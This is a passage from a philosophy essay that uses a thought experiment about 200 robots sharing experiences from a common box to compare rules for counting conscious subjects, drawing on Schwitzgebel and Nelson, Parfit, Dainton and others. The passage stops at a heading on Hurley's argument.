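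| Rule | Subjects under Sharing | Subjects under Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bundle | 200, then 1 | 200, then 200 |
| 2. Chain | 1, then 1 | 200, then 200 |
| 3. Body (leaving the box aside) | 200, then 200 | 200, then 200 |
| 4. Capacity, if the switch idles the private circuits | 200, then 200 | 200, then 200 |
| 4. Capacity, if the switch destroys them | 200, then 1 | 200, then 1 or 200 |
| 5. Type | 200, then 1 | 200, then 1 |

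### Bundles and chains

Under Sharing, a complete bundle before the flip consists of the 999,999 box experiences plus one robot's shape, so there are 200 such bundles. Afterward, the box experiences form the only complete bundle, so the count is 1.

The figure of 200 subjects depends on very few missing links. The 1,000,199 token experiences form about 500 billion pairs, and all of them are unified except the 19,900 pairs of private shapes, roughly one pair in 25 million. But under the bundle rule, a single missing link keeps two experiences out of the same subject, however many other experiences both are linked to. Schwitzgebel and Nelson have doubts about this themselves, and late in their 2025 paper they suggest that the relation that matters might be sufficient unity, which need not be complete. If the standard were loose enough to allow one pair in 25 million to lack unity, there would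 be one subject before the flip as well as after it.

The chain rule gives the same answer without a threshold. The circle is unified with the bell and the bell with the square, so all three belong to one subject, and so does everything else. In *Counting Minds and Mental States*, Vogel calls this relation co-consciousness*, with an asterisk. Despite his doubts about long chains, he grants that it would apparently leave the number of streams as determinate as co-consciousness itself. Under the chain rule, the switch is fairly harmless for the robots, because there was one subject all along and it loses about one in 5,000 of its experiences.

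That subject is strange, though, because it has both the circle and the square but never has them together. One method that Gottlieb and Fischer examine relies on the principle that a single subject has two experiences if and only if the two are phenomenally unified, which rules out such a subject. The bundle rule is consistent with this principle because the circle and the square are never in the same bundle, but anyone who prefers the chain rule has to reject the principle.

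If unity is transitive, the bundle rule and the chain rule always give the same count. Experiences that a chain connects are then also unified directly, so the complete bundles are the same groups as the chains. In an example of Vogel's, five contents stand in a row, and the subject experiences each together with its neighbours only. If there is one token of each content, the bundle rule gives four subjects, one for each neighbouring pair, while the chain rule gives one. Transitivity rules out that arrangement and requires two tokens of each of the three middle contents. This makes eight tokens in four separate pairs, and both rules then give four subjects.

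Under Similarity, the robots' experiences likewise fall into 200 groups with no links between them, and both rules give 200 subjects. Flipping the switch removes one experience from each group and creates no new links, so there are still 200 groups. Anyone who holds that the robots have separate copies of the bell and that the flip leaves a single subject therefore needs something besides these two rules.

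### Bodies and capacities

The switch doesn't change the number of bodies, so the body rule gives 200 before and after. If the box has its own body, the count is 201. Schwitzgebel and Nelson's version of this rule gives 201 persons for the larger system because they allow that the orbiting computer arguably has a body.

The rule is less precise than it looks. If radio connects the box to the robots, they are separate machines, but if cables do, somebody could reasonably count one very large body. Replacing the cables with radio might then change the number of subjects, even if no robot's experience changed. Gottlieb and Fischer argue more generally that if it is even possible for one animal to contain two subjects, as some philosophers believe of split-brain patients, then counting animals cannot be the way to count subjects. The whole animal might have an experience only in a derivative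 sense, because something it contains has that experience.

The capacity rule comes from Dainton's *The Phenomenal Self* (2008). Dainton wants to explain how a person survives dreamless sleep, when the stream of consciousness stops. He argues that a subject is a set of capacities for experience, and that capacities belong to the same subject if they can contribute to unified streams of consciousness. A sleeper still has those capacities, so still exists.

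Dainton would not apply the rule to the robots under Sharing, because he denies that consciousness can be partially unified, but we can still apply it. The box's capacities and the capacity for the circle can contribute to one unified experience, as can the box's capacities and the capacity for the square. But the capacities for the circle and the square cannot. Before the flip there are therefore 200 complete sets, each consisting of the box's capacities plus one other capacity.

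The count after the switch depends on whether the switch idles the private circuits or burns them out. In *From Phenomenal Selves to Hyperselves*, Dainton (2015) says that the identity of a capacity depends on the kind of experience it produces, the conditions that trigger it and its physical base. Idling a circuit changes none of these. The first robot isn't seeing its circle, but it still has the capacity to see it, just as a sleeper has the capacity to hear a bell, so the count stays at 200. If the switch burns out the private circuits, only the box's capacities are left, and under Sharing these form one set. Schwitzgebel and Nelson's prankster can bring the shapes back by flipping the switch again, so the switch seems to idle the circuits.

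In an intermediate case, the prankster very rapidly swaps every circuit for an exact duplicate. Dainton thinks the original capacities might or might not survive this, depending on how capacities are related to their bases, but that the subject survives either way, provided the potential for continuous consciousness is never interrupted. He compares this to a railway's power rail, which can carry an electrical potential whether it is one piece of metal or several laid end to end. If he is right, swapping the circuits without a break would leave 200 subjects.

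The table entry is "1 or 200" because, under Similarity, one box produces 200 tokens of the bell. By Dainton's criteria, the box appears to have only one capacity for bell experiences, since there is one kind of experience, one set of triggers and one base. With the private circuits destroyed, there would be a single subject with 200 streams of consciousness. Dainton could accept this, since he allows subjects to have several streams at once. But one might instead say that the base of each robot's bell experience includes some of the machinery in that robot's body. Then there are 200 capacities for the bell, and 200 subjects remain.

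### Robots whose experience is exactly alike

Before the switch, every robot has a shape that no other robot has, so there are 200 types of total field. Afterward there is one type. This count is the same whether the robots share tokens or have copies, so the type rule gives a collapse even under Similarity.

The nearest published view is Unification, the thesis, which Bostrom rejects, that two brains in exactly the same state have only one experience. It concerns the number of experiences, not subjects, but it offers another way to reach the same result. If the robots' copies become one token once nothing distinguishes the robots, the bundle rule gives one subject after the flip. The copies can't merge until the total fields match, because if any two experiences that were exactly alike had to be one, there would have been a single bell experience before the flip, and Similarity would have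 turned into Sharing.

Bostrom argues against Arnold Zuboff, who in *One Self* (1990) imagines you and a duplicate lying unconscious side by side while somebody exchanges your bodies bit by bit. No single exchange seems to make you change places with the duplicate, yet once every bit has moved, the two of you have in effect changed places. Zuboff concludes that one person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that there can be two streams of experience throughout, one for each lump of brain matter, whatever we decide about the person.

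Zuboff's view gives a lower count than the type rule. Bostrom quotes him as holding that there is only one person in all conscious life, so on this view the 200 robots were never more than one person, even when each had its own shape. The type rule is more moderate but also has odd results. Two people on distant planets whose total experience happened to match for a second would be one subject for that second. And if two of the robots had happened to see exactly the same faint circle, there would have been 199 subjects before the flip, even if the robots had no circuits in common.

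### Counting the experiences too

Under Sharing, the flip cuts the number of tokens by only 0.02%, from 1,000,199 to 999,999, but it cuts the number of subjects, as counted by the bundle rule, by 99.5%.

Under Similarity, if the copies stay distinct, the number of tokens falls only from 200,000,000 to 199,999,800. If the copies merge, it falls to 999,999. Of the 199,000,001 tokens lost, only 200 are shapes. The other 198,999,801 are copies of the bell, the warmth and so on, which the box still processes as it did before.

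On this version, the number of tokens also falls by 99.5%. A defender of Similarity with collapse can therefore say that the loss of 199 subjects comes with an equally large loss of experience. But the robots could not notice the loss, because each would still have all its experiences except one.

These figures mean little if a unified field is just one experience, because each complete bundle then contains a single token. The number of experiences then equals the number of subjects under the bundle rule, so it isn't a separate measure of how much the flip has changed.

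### One robot at a time

Suppose each robot has its own switch, and the prankster turns off the private experiences one at a time. The next table shows how the counts change as fewer robots have a private shape. In the last column, copies merge whenever two robots' total fields become exactly alike.

| Private shapes left | Subjects by the bundle rule, under Sharing | Subjects by the type rule | Tokens under Sharing | Tokens under Similarity, with merging |
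|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 1,000,199 | 200,000,000 |
| 199 | 199 | 200 | 1,000,198 | 199,999,999 |
| 198 | 198 | 199 | 1,000,197 | 198,999,999 |
| 100 | 100 | 101 | 1,000,099 | 100,999,999 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1,000,001 | 2,999,999 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1,000,000 | 1,999,999 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 999,999 | 999,999 |

If *k* shapes are left, the bundle rule under Sharing gives *k* subjects, or 1 when *k* is 0, so the count runs 200, 199, 198 and so on down to 2, 1, 1. Every removal except the last reduces the count by one. When the first robot loses its circle, everything it experiences is also part of the other 199 robots' fields, so its own field is no longer a complete bundle. The last removal leaves one subject, now without its shape, because there is no larger field to contain the box experiences. The 199 subjects that disappear one by one here are the same 199 that disappear when the prankster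 flips the original switch.

The first robot still hears the bell and feels the warmth, and it has lost only a shape it could barely see, but it no longer has a subject to itself. When the other 199 robots lose their shapes, the box experiences become a complete bundle and the first robot's total field is a subject again, even though nothing about that robot has changed in the meantime. Mørch (2025) identifies the source of this oddity in *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap*, when discussing theories on which only the largest of several overlapping systems is conscious. Whether a system is the largest depends on what exists outside it. In the same way, whether a bundle is complete depends on which other experiences there are.

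Mørch does not require a subject to be complete. In her example of overlap, one subject has a colour, a smell and an emotion, and a second subject has the very same colour and smell without the emotion. She argues that no such pair could exist, but she still describes it as two subjects. Under the bundle rule, the second would not count as a subject, because its whole field lies within the first one's.

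Under the type rule, such a field does count. When the first circle goes, the first robot's total field is still unique because it is the only one without a shape, so the count stays at 200. When the second robot loses its square, the two robots' total fields match, and the count drops to 199. Each later removal lowers the count by one, so the series runs 200, 200, 199 and down to 2, 1. Under the bundle rule, the removal that leaves the count unchanged is the last rather than the first.

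Schwitzgebel and Nelson compare overlapping fields to sets of numbers. If we erase the 1 from {1, 2, 3} and the 4 from {2, 3, 4}, only one set is left, {2, 3}. This fits both the type rule and the bundle rule as long as we erase the two numbers together. If we erase only the 1, we still have two sets, {2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}. The type rule would give two subjects at this stage and the bundle rule only one, so counting sets is more like the type rule.

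The chain rule gives one subject at every stage under Sharing. Under Similarity, it gives 200 at every stage if the copies stay distinct. The body rule gives 200 throughout, and so does the capacity rule if the switches only idle the circuits. If the switches destroy the circuits, the capacity rule gives the same series of counts under Sharing as the bundle rule, because each damaged robot has only capacities that the others also have.

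Under Similarity with merging, the number of subjects follows the same series as under the type rule, but the experiences disappear unevenly. The first removal takes away one token, the circle. The second takes away the square and merges two sets of 999,999 copies into one, so a million tokens disappear at once. Each of the remaining 198 removals takes away another million.

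## Can so small a change turn 200 subjects into one?

If the robots share their box experiences, the bundle rule gives 200 subjects before the flip and one after it. In their 2023 paper, Schwitzgebel and Nelson treat this result as a cost. They don't set the objection out in steps, but it seems to run as follows:

1. The flip changes each robot's field of experience by only one part in a million.
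2. The number of subjects is a weighty fact.
3. Weighty facts do not turn on such small changes.
4. Therefore, the flip does not reduce 200 subjects to one.

The figure of one in a million follows from the description of the case. The claim that important facts do not depend on small changes sounds like common sense, and the philosopher Derek Parfit famously defends something close to it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines surgeons who replace some of his cells with cells like Greta Garbo's. In the mildest case they replace only a few, and in the most extreme they destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo. If there is always a definite answer to whether the person who wakes up is Parfit, then somewhere in the series a few extra cells determine whether he lives or dies. Parfit finds it hard to believe that so few cells could make this difference, or that there is a sharp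 line nobody could ever locate.

In the robot case, we know where the line is. Two overlapping bundles are both complete only as long as each contains something the other lacks, so the number of subjects falls when that stops being true. The line isn't arbitrary either, because the difference between having one experience of your own and having none is unlike the difference between being 40% and 41% Garbo. So only Parfit's first complaint still applies, that the difference is too slight to matter so much.

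One vote in a million can decide an election, but then the winner takes office and a great deal changes. Nothing comparable happens when the prankster flips the switch. The robots go on walking and talking, and none of them reports that 199 minds have gone. Schwitzgebel and Nelson make a similar point about adding or removing a sliver of connectivity in a system, after which nobody would cry out, "I've split into 201 pieces!" They conclude that their opponent's view separates consciousness from psychology in a strange way. But a defender of collapse should expect no such reports, because a robot can report on its own field, and nothing in that field indicates how many others there are. Similarly, you couldn't tell by introspection whether everyone in the next room had just lost consciousness.

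A better reply is that the number of complete bundles depends on how the fields differ from one another, and the flip removes all of those differences. The figure of one part in a million measures only how much each field changes. Suppose the prankster instead gives each robot a new shape of its own. Each field changes at least as much as before, yet there are still 200 subjects. Or suppose the engineers switch off everything in the box except the bell. Each robot loses nearly all its experience, but it still has the bell and its own shape, so the bundle rule still gives 200 subjects.

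A critic could use these examples to question whether the number of subjects matters much. If the number stays the same when the robots lose almost everything they experience, it is unclear why a fall in the number should matter so much. A commenter on *Mostly Overlapping Minds* similarly suggested that if a subject is by definition a maximal set of unified experiences, the jump merely follows from the definition and seems trivial. Parfit allows that someone could stipulate where in his series he stops existing, but he thinks an arbitrary line could not make one outcome as good as survival and the next as bad as death.

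The objection therefore needs a single sense of "subject" on which a small change can alter the number of subjects and that number matters a great deal. If a subject is just a complete bundle, a small change can alter the number, but the number may not matter much. If a subject is someone whose existence matters a great deal, the number matters too, but the bundle rule may be a bad way to find it. Discrete phenomenal realists have more trouble with the objection than most people do, because they think the number of subjects is a deep fact about the world and so can't easily dismiss a change in it as a matter of definition.

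### Two lists of numbers

By 2025, Schwitzgebel and Nelson were much less troubled by jumps of this kind. They point out that the whole numbers from 1 to 999,999 and those from 2 to 1,000,000 are two sets, even though they share almost all their members. Two regions of space can also overlap almost completely and still be two. If unity is not transitive, fields of experience might be countable in the same way.

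They then ask whether this brings back a sharp, inelegant jump, and answer with their comparison to written lists. If we erase the 1 from [1, 2, 3] and the 4 from [2, 3, 4], both lists name the same set, where before they named two. This clean change from two to one need not seem bizarre, because the sets differed only slightly and that difference is now gone.

The comparison supports collapse only if subjects are enough like sets. After the erasing, the page still has two written lists, both reading [2, 3], although they name one set. Someone who thinks each robot has its own copies will say that subjects are like the written lists. The set {1, 2, 3} also still exists, though it is no longer listed on the page, so the erasing is unlike 199 subjects going out of existence. The regions of space are a closer match for Sharing, since two overlapping regions have their common part only once,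 and trimming away the rest leaves just that one region.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson still object to counting subjects this way, but they now object to the number before the flip. They describe two cases. In the first, two aliens each have a million vivid experiences of their own and share only the faint sound of a distant motor. These are plausibly two subjects. In the second, a million experiences are shared, and the only exceptions are a green dot at the left edge of vision and a red dot at the right, which are not unified with each other. They think this is plausibly one very slightly disunified subject, and that calling each of the two fields a subject "seems wrongheaded". The system works almost exactly as a single subject would, and seems almost the same to introspection. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that ordinary people are often not fully unified. If he was right, this way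 of counting would find a second subject in a person after even the smallest lapse in unity.

The 200 robots resemble the case of the two dots far more than the case of the motor. If Schwitzgebel and Nelson are right about the dots, there were never 200 subjects, and the switch removes a slight disunity from something that was already close to one subject.

Schwitzgebel had given another reason for suspicion in *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable*. He imagines two million mental processes, numbered in order. If the first million are linked only to one another, and likewise the second million, there are two subjects. If each process is instead linked to every process within a million places of it, there are about one and a half times as many connections. But if every distinct group of linked processes is a subject, there are now two million subjects. Schwitzgebel finds it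 surprising that so少 a change could add so many. The same happens in the robots' case, where adding 200 faint shapes to the box experiences alone is enough to add 199 subjects.

We could avoid the inflated figure by counting differently. A cloud has no sharp edge, so millions of slightly different collections of droplets could equally well be the cloud. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that in everyday life we count by almost-identity, treating things that overlap almost completely as one. If we count the robots' fields this way, there is one before the flip and one after it, so the number doesn't collapse. But Segal (2025), in *Materialism and Mental Manyism*, argues that counting this way is harmless for clouds but not for conscious subjects, because each subject has interests of its own. Segal finds it overwhelmingly plausible that we should count strictly when we ask how many subjects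 an action benefits.

Almost-identity also gives no clear count of the subjects in Schwitzgebel's row of processes. Neighbouring groups are almost identical, but the groups around the first and last processes share only two members. Subjects are easier to count in the robot case because every field overlaps every other to the same extent.

### How sudden is the change?

Much of the shock comes from the drop from 200 subjects to one in a single flip. But when the prankster turns off the shapes one at a time, no step removes more than one subject. The original switch takes all these steps at once, much as a theatre's main switch can put out 200 lamps. Going from two robots to 200 makes the collapse more vivid but no harder to believe. The objection has to be that even one subject is too much to lose when a barely noticeable shape disappears.

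We could try to make each step gradual by slowly dimming the shape, such as one robot's circle. According to a discrete phenomenal realist, there is something it is like to see the circle until, at some moment, there isn't, just as with the last grey dot in a shrinking visual field. The robot's bundle stops being a separate subject at that moment, so the collapse adds no sharp boundary beyond those the realist already accepts. Someone who thinks that experiences can fade through borderline stages can treat the subject in the same way. While it is unclear whether the circle is still there, it is also unclear whether there is a separate subject who has it.

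This makes the bundle rule's jumps less objectionable than a jump caused by one extra wire between two brains. An extra wire could change the number of subjects without adding or removing any experience. Under the bundle rule, every loss of a subject comes with the loss of an experience, however faint.

### The extra price of copies

If only one subject remains under Similarity, 199 copies of each box experience must either vanish or become identical with the one left. Yet the box runs exactly as before and is still linked to all 200 bodies.

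If the copies vanish, the same processing over the same links supports 200 bells before the flip and one after. Only the private shapes have changed, so the extra bells must have depended on them, even though a barely visible circle seems to have nothing to do with whether anyone hears a bell. There is also no reason for one bell to stay rather than another, since all 200 were related to the box in the same way.

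If the copies instead become one, this conflicts with the necessity of identity, the principle that if x and y are the same thing, they could not have been two things. The argument is that everything is necessarily identical with itself, so x is necessarily identical with x. If y is x, whatever is true of x is true of y, so y is also necessarily identical with x. The same reasoning applies to time. At every moment when x exists, x is identical with x, so if y is x, there was never a moment when x and y were two.

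We can see the difficulty without the general principle. Before the flip, A's bell was unified with the circle and B's bell was not. If the two bells are now one bell, then that bell both was and was not unified with the circle before the flip, which is impossible.

If Bostrom is right that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, then experiences don't merge just because they are exactly alike. So the lack of any remaining difference between the robots wouldn't explain why their experiences of the bell merge either.

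Parfit discusses two unusual views of identity in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, a chapter of his 1984 book, when he asks what happens to a person who divides. One view makes identity relative to times, so that two things might be distinct on Monday and the same on Tuesday. Parfit says this is radically different from the way we now think. The other is Lewis's view that when one person seems to divide into two, two people had shared the body all along. If we apply Lewis's view to merging instead of dividing, the 200 bells share their last stretch after the flip, as several roads might share their last mile. No two bells ever become one, so the view is consistent with the necessity of identity. But there are still 200 bells, and a defender of collapse would have to count stretches of experience instead of whole experiences to reach one.

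A safer answer is that all 200 old bells end at the flip and a new one begins, so no two things become one. This is consistent, but it means that nearly 200 million experiences end and just under a million replace them, even though the box does nothing different.

*Counting Minds and Mental States* gives an example that shows how odd this is. It concerns the chains that Vogel distrusts, again with a limit of three links. Suppose somebody has an itch, a smell, a taste and a tune, in that order, each unified only with its neighbours. This is one stream. If the person had also felt an ache, between the itch and the smell, the chain would have had four links, so there would have been two streams. One way to divide them puts the itch, the ache and a smell in one stream, and a smell, the taste and the tune in the other.

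There would then have been two smells where there is actually one. Vogel finds it wrong to say of either that it would have been the actual smell. It sounds at least as bad to say that the actual smell would not have existed if the person had felt the ache. The ache is extraneous to the smell, so the smell's existence should not depend on it.

Vogel uses the example against partial unity and recommends separate copies to avoid the trouble. But the trouble returns for a defender of Similarity who also accepts collapse. If the shapes start turned off, there is a single bell, and flipping the switch makes 200. Either the original bell is one of the 200, with no reason why it is that one rather than another, or it has ceased to exist because a few robots can now see faint shapes. Similarity without collapse avoids this because there are 200 bells throughout, and Sharing avoids it because there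 is only ever one.

### Which subject is left?

Anyone who accepts sharing still has to explain what happens to the subjects. Parfit's case of division helps set out the options. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into each of his two brothers' bodies, and both of the resulting people seem to remember his life. He survives either as neither of them, as one, as the other, or as both. The robots' case goes in the opposite direction, from many subjects to one, so the subject that remains after the flip is either none of the original 200, exactly one of them, or all of them.

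It is hard to see how the resulting subject could be exactly one of the original 200, since every robot had the same box experiences and a single shape, and the prankster turned off all the shapes together. It also can't be all of them, because 200 distinct subjects would then be one subject, and the necessity of identity rules this out for subjects as much as for bells.

The loss of all 200 earlier subjects is less alarming than it sounds, because a subject here is only a momentary bundle of experiences. Your own bundle is replaced by another whenever an itch fades, and nobody calls this a death. It is more useful to ask which of the earlier subjects the remaining one continues. Arguably it continues them all equally, since it carries on 999,999 of the million experiences that each of them had.

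Parfit takes a similar view of division. He thinks the best description is that neither of the resulting people is him, but that this should not bother him much, because his relation to each of them contains everything that ordinary survival contains, and the only thing wrong is that there are two of them. We can say something similar about the robots. If A had been the only robot connected to the box, losing the circle would have been a trivial event in its life. Flipping the switch has exactly the same effects in and around A when 199 other robots are connected.

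Joining differs from dividing in that when two people fuse, the result can't keep everything from both. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, Parfit found it less absurd to regard fusion as death than to regard division as death, because some of your psychology would disappear. He still thought it implausible, especially if you had a suitable partner. In *A Response* (1987), Parfit agreed with a critic that the case of two people fusing raises many doubts, and said he had given it little more than a glance for that reason. The robots' case avoids some of these doubts because each robot gives up one faint shape and everything else already matches, so there are no clashing memories or ambitions to reconcile.

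### Flipping the switch back

When the prankster turns the shapes on again, there are 200 subjects once more. If subjects last only a moment, these are not the same 200 as before, but then no subject in your head lasts from one second to the next either. A more interesting question is whether the same 200 continuing streams have resumed.

Parfit uses the example of a gold watch to show how a thing might stop existing and start again. The watch lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month before the repairer reassembles it. On one view, there was no watch during that month, but the reassembled watch is the same one because all its parts continued to exist. On another view, the watch existed all along, in pieces.

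The robots' streams are harder to trace, because they have nearly all their parts in common. We can distinguish them only by the one private part of each, which is made anew whenever the streams return, or by the body it appears in. In the ordinary version of the case, the circle comes back in A's body and the square in B's, and it is natural to say that the same two streams have returned. But suppose the engineers swap the private circuits while the switch is off, so that the circle comes back in B's body and the square in A's. We could say that the two streams have changed bodies, or that they have stayed where they were and exchanged shapes. It is hard to find anything that would make one description right and the other wrong.

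Parfit would probably call the question empty. He compares such cases to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name, the same rules and perhaps some of the old members. We could ask whether it is the same club or a new one exactly like it, but these would not be two different possibilities. If the prankster turns the shapes off and on ten times, there will have been 200 streams if the old ones return each time and 2,200 if they never do, not counting the single subject in between. Nothing that any robot experiences or remembers would be evidence for either number.

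A discrete phenomenal realist can't dismiss the question so easily. The realist's claim is about how many subjects there are at a time, so it doesn't strictly require a definite answer about which of them return. But if streams of experience are deep and sharply separate, there ought to be a fact about whether a particular one has started again. A realist who treats this as a matter of description will find it hard to explain why the number of subjects at a moment is never a matter of description too.

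### Can B's circuits affect the subject in A?

Under the bundle rule, whether a robot without a shape has a subject to itself depends on the other robots. This looks wrong. Williams (2011), in *Part-Intrinsicality*, observes that being a person and surviving both seem intrinsic, in that they seem to depend on what goes on with you and not on what happens around you. On Williams's definition, something has a property intrinsically if every exact duplicate of it has that property.

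By this test, being a subject is not intrinsic. Once A's circle is off, turning off the other robots' shapes changes whether A's field is a subject, even though the internal workings of A and the box stay exactly the same.

Only a robot with no experience of its own depends on the others in this way, though. As long as A has its circle, A's bundle is complete whatever happens in B.

Many ordinary properties work like this. All of you except one fingertip is not a second person. But if you lost the fingertip, that remaining part would be a person, even if nothing in it changed. Williams calls personhood a maximal property for this kind of reason, and tries to define a weaker sense in which it is almost intrinsic.

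Identity over time is more contentious. Munoz Corcuera (2024), in *Is What Matters Present in a Fission Scenario?*, discusses Noonan's view that the existence of a third thing can't be why one thing isn't the same as another. If that is right, the other robots' shapes can't be why A's stream ends when its circle goes. But Garrett, writing in the journal *Sorites*, replies that any plausible account of the identity of artefacts already allows outside facts to matter. The usual example is the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one. The repaired ship seems to be the original, unless somebody has collected the old planks and built a rival. Vogel draws the opposite conclusion from the same ship because he finds it highly unintuitive that the answer should depend on what happens to the discarded planks. Parfit (2007), in *Persons, bodies, and human beings*, sides with Garrett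 and compares identity to being an only child, which depends on whether any siblings have been born.

Under Sharing, the dependence on B's circuits is a minor problem. The experiences of the bell and the warmth are still there in A whatever those circuits do, and the circuits affect only whether these experiences make up a whole subject or part of a larger one. Under Similarity with collapse, B's circuits can also affect how many experiences there are. Suppose A has lost its circle and B is the only robot that still has a shape. A's bell and B's bell are then two experiences. When B's square goes out, there is only one bell experience. An event in B's private circuits, which have no link to A, has therefore either ended a bell experience or merged it with another.

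## What could keep 200 subjects apart if their experiences are the same?

These troubles with vanishing subjects and merging bells come from supposing that the flip changes the number of subjects, which a discrete phenomenal realist can deny. On this view, there were 200 subjects with a million experiences each, and there are now 200 with 999,999 each, because each has lost only a faint shape. But before the flip, each subject had a shape that the others lacked. Afterward, their experiences are exactly the same, so it is hard to say what makes them 200 separate subjects.

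Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) object that such subjects would differ metaphysically but not in experience, "contrary to the general spirit of phenomenal realism about minds". People who think consciousness is real and deep tend to count minds by asking what experiences there are and which of them somebody has together. If the answers don't determine the number of minds, something other than experience does. The number might then depend on bodies or wiring, and it is unclear why anyone should expect it to be sharp.

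The complaint is a bigger problem for Sharing than for Similarity. If "what experiences there are" means which types there are, two people with exactly similar experiences would be one subject. Few realists accept that, and Bostrom rejects a similar claim about the experiences of identical brains. If the phrase means which tokens there are, Similarity gives an acceptable answer, since there are 200 separate sets of tokens after the flip. Under Sharing there is only one set, so a subject that is just a complete bundle of experiences can't exist 200 times over, any more than there can be two sets whose only member is the number 2. Anyone who accepts Sharing but denies that the subjects collapse into one must therefore hold that subjects have experiences without being made of them.

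The objection to Similarity is instead that it is extravagant. Schwitzgebel and Nelson call it "ontologically unparsimonious phenomenal inflation", because one set of processes gives rise to 200 experiences of the bell that nobody could tell apart. One answer may be that different subjects always have different experiences, which follows from Bayne's rule and from a similar account that Cutter discusses in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*. Any extravagance would then lie in having 200 subjects, because 200 subjects who hear the bell automatically have 200 experiences of it, just as 200 shareholders in one company have 200 shareholdings.

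The flip also takes away the reason for positing copies, since transitivity no longer requires them. A defender can say that the copies remain because nothing has removed them. But if engineers had built the box and the 200 bodies with the shapes turned off from the start, nobody would have had a reason to posit 200 bells.

### What else could separate them

A defender of no collapse needs something other than present experience to distinguish the subjects. The robots still have separate bodies and idle private circuits. They have different pasts and perhaps different futures, and they are disposed to diverge if somebody flips the switch back. Or perhaps each has its own soul, or is a different subject from the others without any further explanation.

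We can test these candidates by changing the case. An engineer might destroy the idle circuits or weld the switch in the off position. Or the robots might never have had their shapes turned on, so their past experiences would be exactly alike. The table shows which differences remain in each variation.

| Possible separator | Idle circuits destroyed | Same past experience | Switch welded off |
|---|---|---|---|
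| Bodies | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Idle private circuits | Gone | Remains | Remains |
| Different past experience | Remains | Gone | Remains |
| Different future experience | Gone | Remains | Gone |
| Dispositions to diverge | Gone | Remains | Arguably gone |
| Souls or bare identities | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Bodies pass every test, but after the flip they contribute nothing to what anyone experiences. The robots now resemble the extreme version of Aleph's story, in which one mind has 200 sets of sense organs. Suppose the engineer unplugs one body and the box carries on as before. If bodies separate subjects, one subject has gone, though every type of experience that existed before still exists. Now suppose the engineer unplugs all 200 bodies and the dream of the bell continues in the box. Either that experience has no subject, or the box had a subject of its own all along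 and there were 201 subjects in total.

Idle circuits are a worse answer to what keeps the subjects apart. Destroying a circuit that isn't running changes no one's experience. If destroying it still ends a subject, the number of subjects can fall without any change in experience. That is harder to accept than the collapse the defender wanted to avoid, where the prankster's switch at least removed a shape. In his comment on *Mostly Overlapping Minds*, Wagoner distinguished the two robots by what would survive if one robot's private parts stopped working. That test worked while the circle and the square were there, but after the flip, shutting down A's private circuits takes nothing from A or B.

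One person can have experiences that never occur together, so the fact that the circle and the square can never appear together may not show that the circuits matter. The duck-rabbit drawing looks like a duck or like a rabbit, never both at once. We still count the person looking at it as one subject, because the duck and the rabbit can follow one another in one stream of consciousness. The circle and the square arguably can too. If the engineer turns on A's circle for a second and then B's square, with all the other shapes off, the box hears its bell throughout. This could be one subject who sees a circle and then a square, even though only A's body could report the circle and only B's body could report the square.

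Different pasts may be enough to make 200 continuing persons, just as Lewis's view allows 200 roads to share one strip of tarmac. But the question here is about subjects at a moment, which are more like the strips than the roads. If pasts settled how many there were, two systems could be exactly alike today, yet one could contain 200 subjects and the other only one, because the robots in the first saw faint shapes last week. If futures settled it, and the prankster will toss a coin tomorrow to decide whether to turn the shapes back on, the number of subjects today would depend on how the coin lands. Segal assumes that whether something is conscious doesn't depend on its surroundings. Anyone who finds that plausible will probably be reluctant to let the number of subjects depend on a future coin toss.

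Dispositions to diverge do not depend on the coin, because the robots have them whether or not anyone uses the switch. Welding the switch might not remove them either, just as packing a glass in foam does not stop it being fragile. But then the dispositions depend on the idle circuits, and the engineer can remove both without affecting any experience. Dispositions to diverge are also too common to be what separates subjects. The two halves of your brain would diverge to some extent if a surgeon cut the fibres between them, and this does not seem to make you two subjects now.

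A discrete phenomenal realist has another reason to avoid most of these separators. Schwitzgebel and Nelson left them out of their definition of "subject" because whole-number counting is easier to doubt when bodies or memories are involved. A realist who relies on features like these to keep 200 subjects apart may find that the number of subjects need not be a whole number.

### Souls and iron spheres

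Nobody has described half a soul, so souls may seem to avoid this. Cutter thinks dualists are well placed to say how many subjects there are, because they can suppose that the laws connecting brains with immaterial subjects give exactly one subject per person. But he grants that one could also describe laws that give too many. For the robots, the law might assign a soul to each box or to each body linked to a box, and nothing in the robots' experience would favour either law.

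It is also unclear what would make 200 souls distinct. The historian of philosophy Margaret Wilson observed that Descartes never explains what distinguishes one soul from another, and suggested that he would have to appeal to differences in their thoughts, memories and attitudes. Robots with the same past and the same present experience have no such differences, so their souls would have to be distinct without anything making them distinct.

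Leibniz held that things alike in every respect are one thing, a principle known as the identity of indiscernibles. In the best-known counterexample, from a 1952 dialogue by the philosopher Max Black, a universe contains only two iron spheres, some distance apart and of the same size, colour and temperature. Nobody can pick one out as the sphere on the left, because nothing else in the universe fixes which side is left. Whatever is true of one sphere is true of the other, including that it lies at a certain distance from a sphere exactly like itself, yet there seem to be two of them.

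If Black is right, two things can be exactly alike without being the same thing, so a defender of no collapse doesn't need to find a quality that one subject has and another lacks. Some philosophers resist the example. Ian Hacking pointed out that the same description could fit a single sphere in a curved space, where a traveller who left the sphere in a straight line would arrive back at it. Anyone who says that there are two spheres is then assuming what the example is supposed to prove.

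Even people who accept Black's example may hesitate over the robots, because the spheres are in different places and are made of different iron. Michael Della Rocca used this point in 2005 to challenge Black's supporters. If two things can be distinct without differing in any quality, he asked, why not suppose that there are twenty spheres wherever there appears to be one, all in the same place and sharing all their parts? Most people want to rule this out. They could say that things of one kind can't share all their parts at the same time, but this would also count against 200 subjects with one set of experiences.

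Under Similarity, the subjects have different token experiences. But these tokens are exactly alike and come from the same processes in the same box, so Della Rocca's question applies to them too. If there can be 200 experiences of a bell where one process seems to produce only one, there could just as well be 4,000.

### Hurley's argument about "I"

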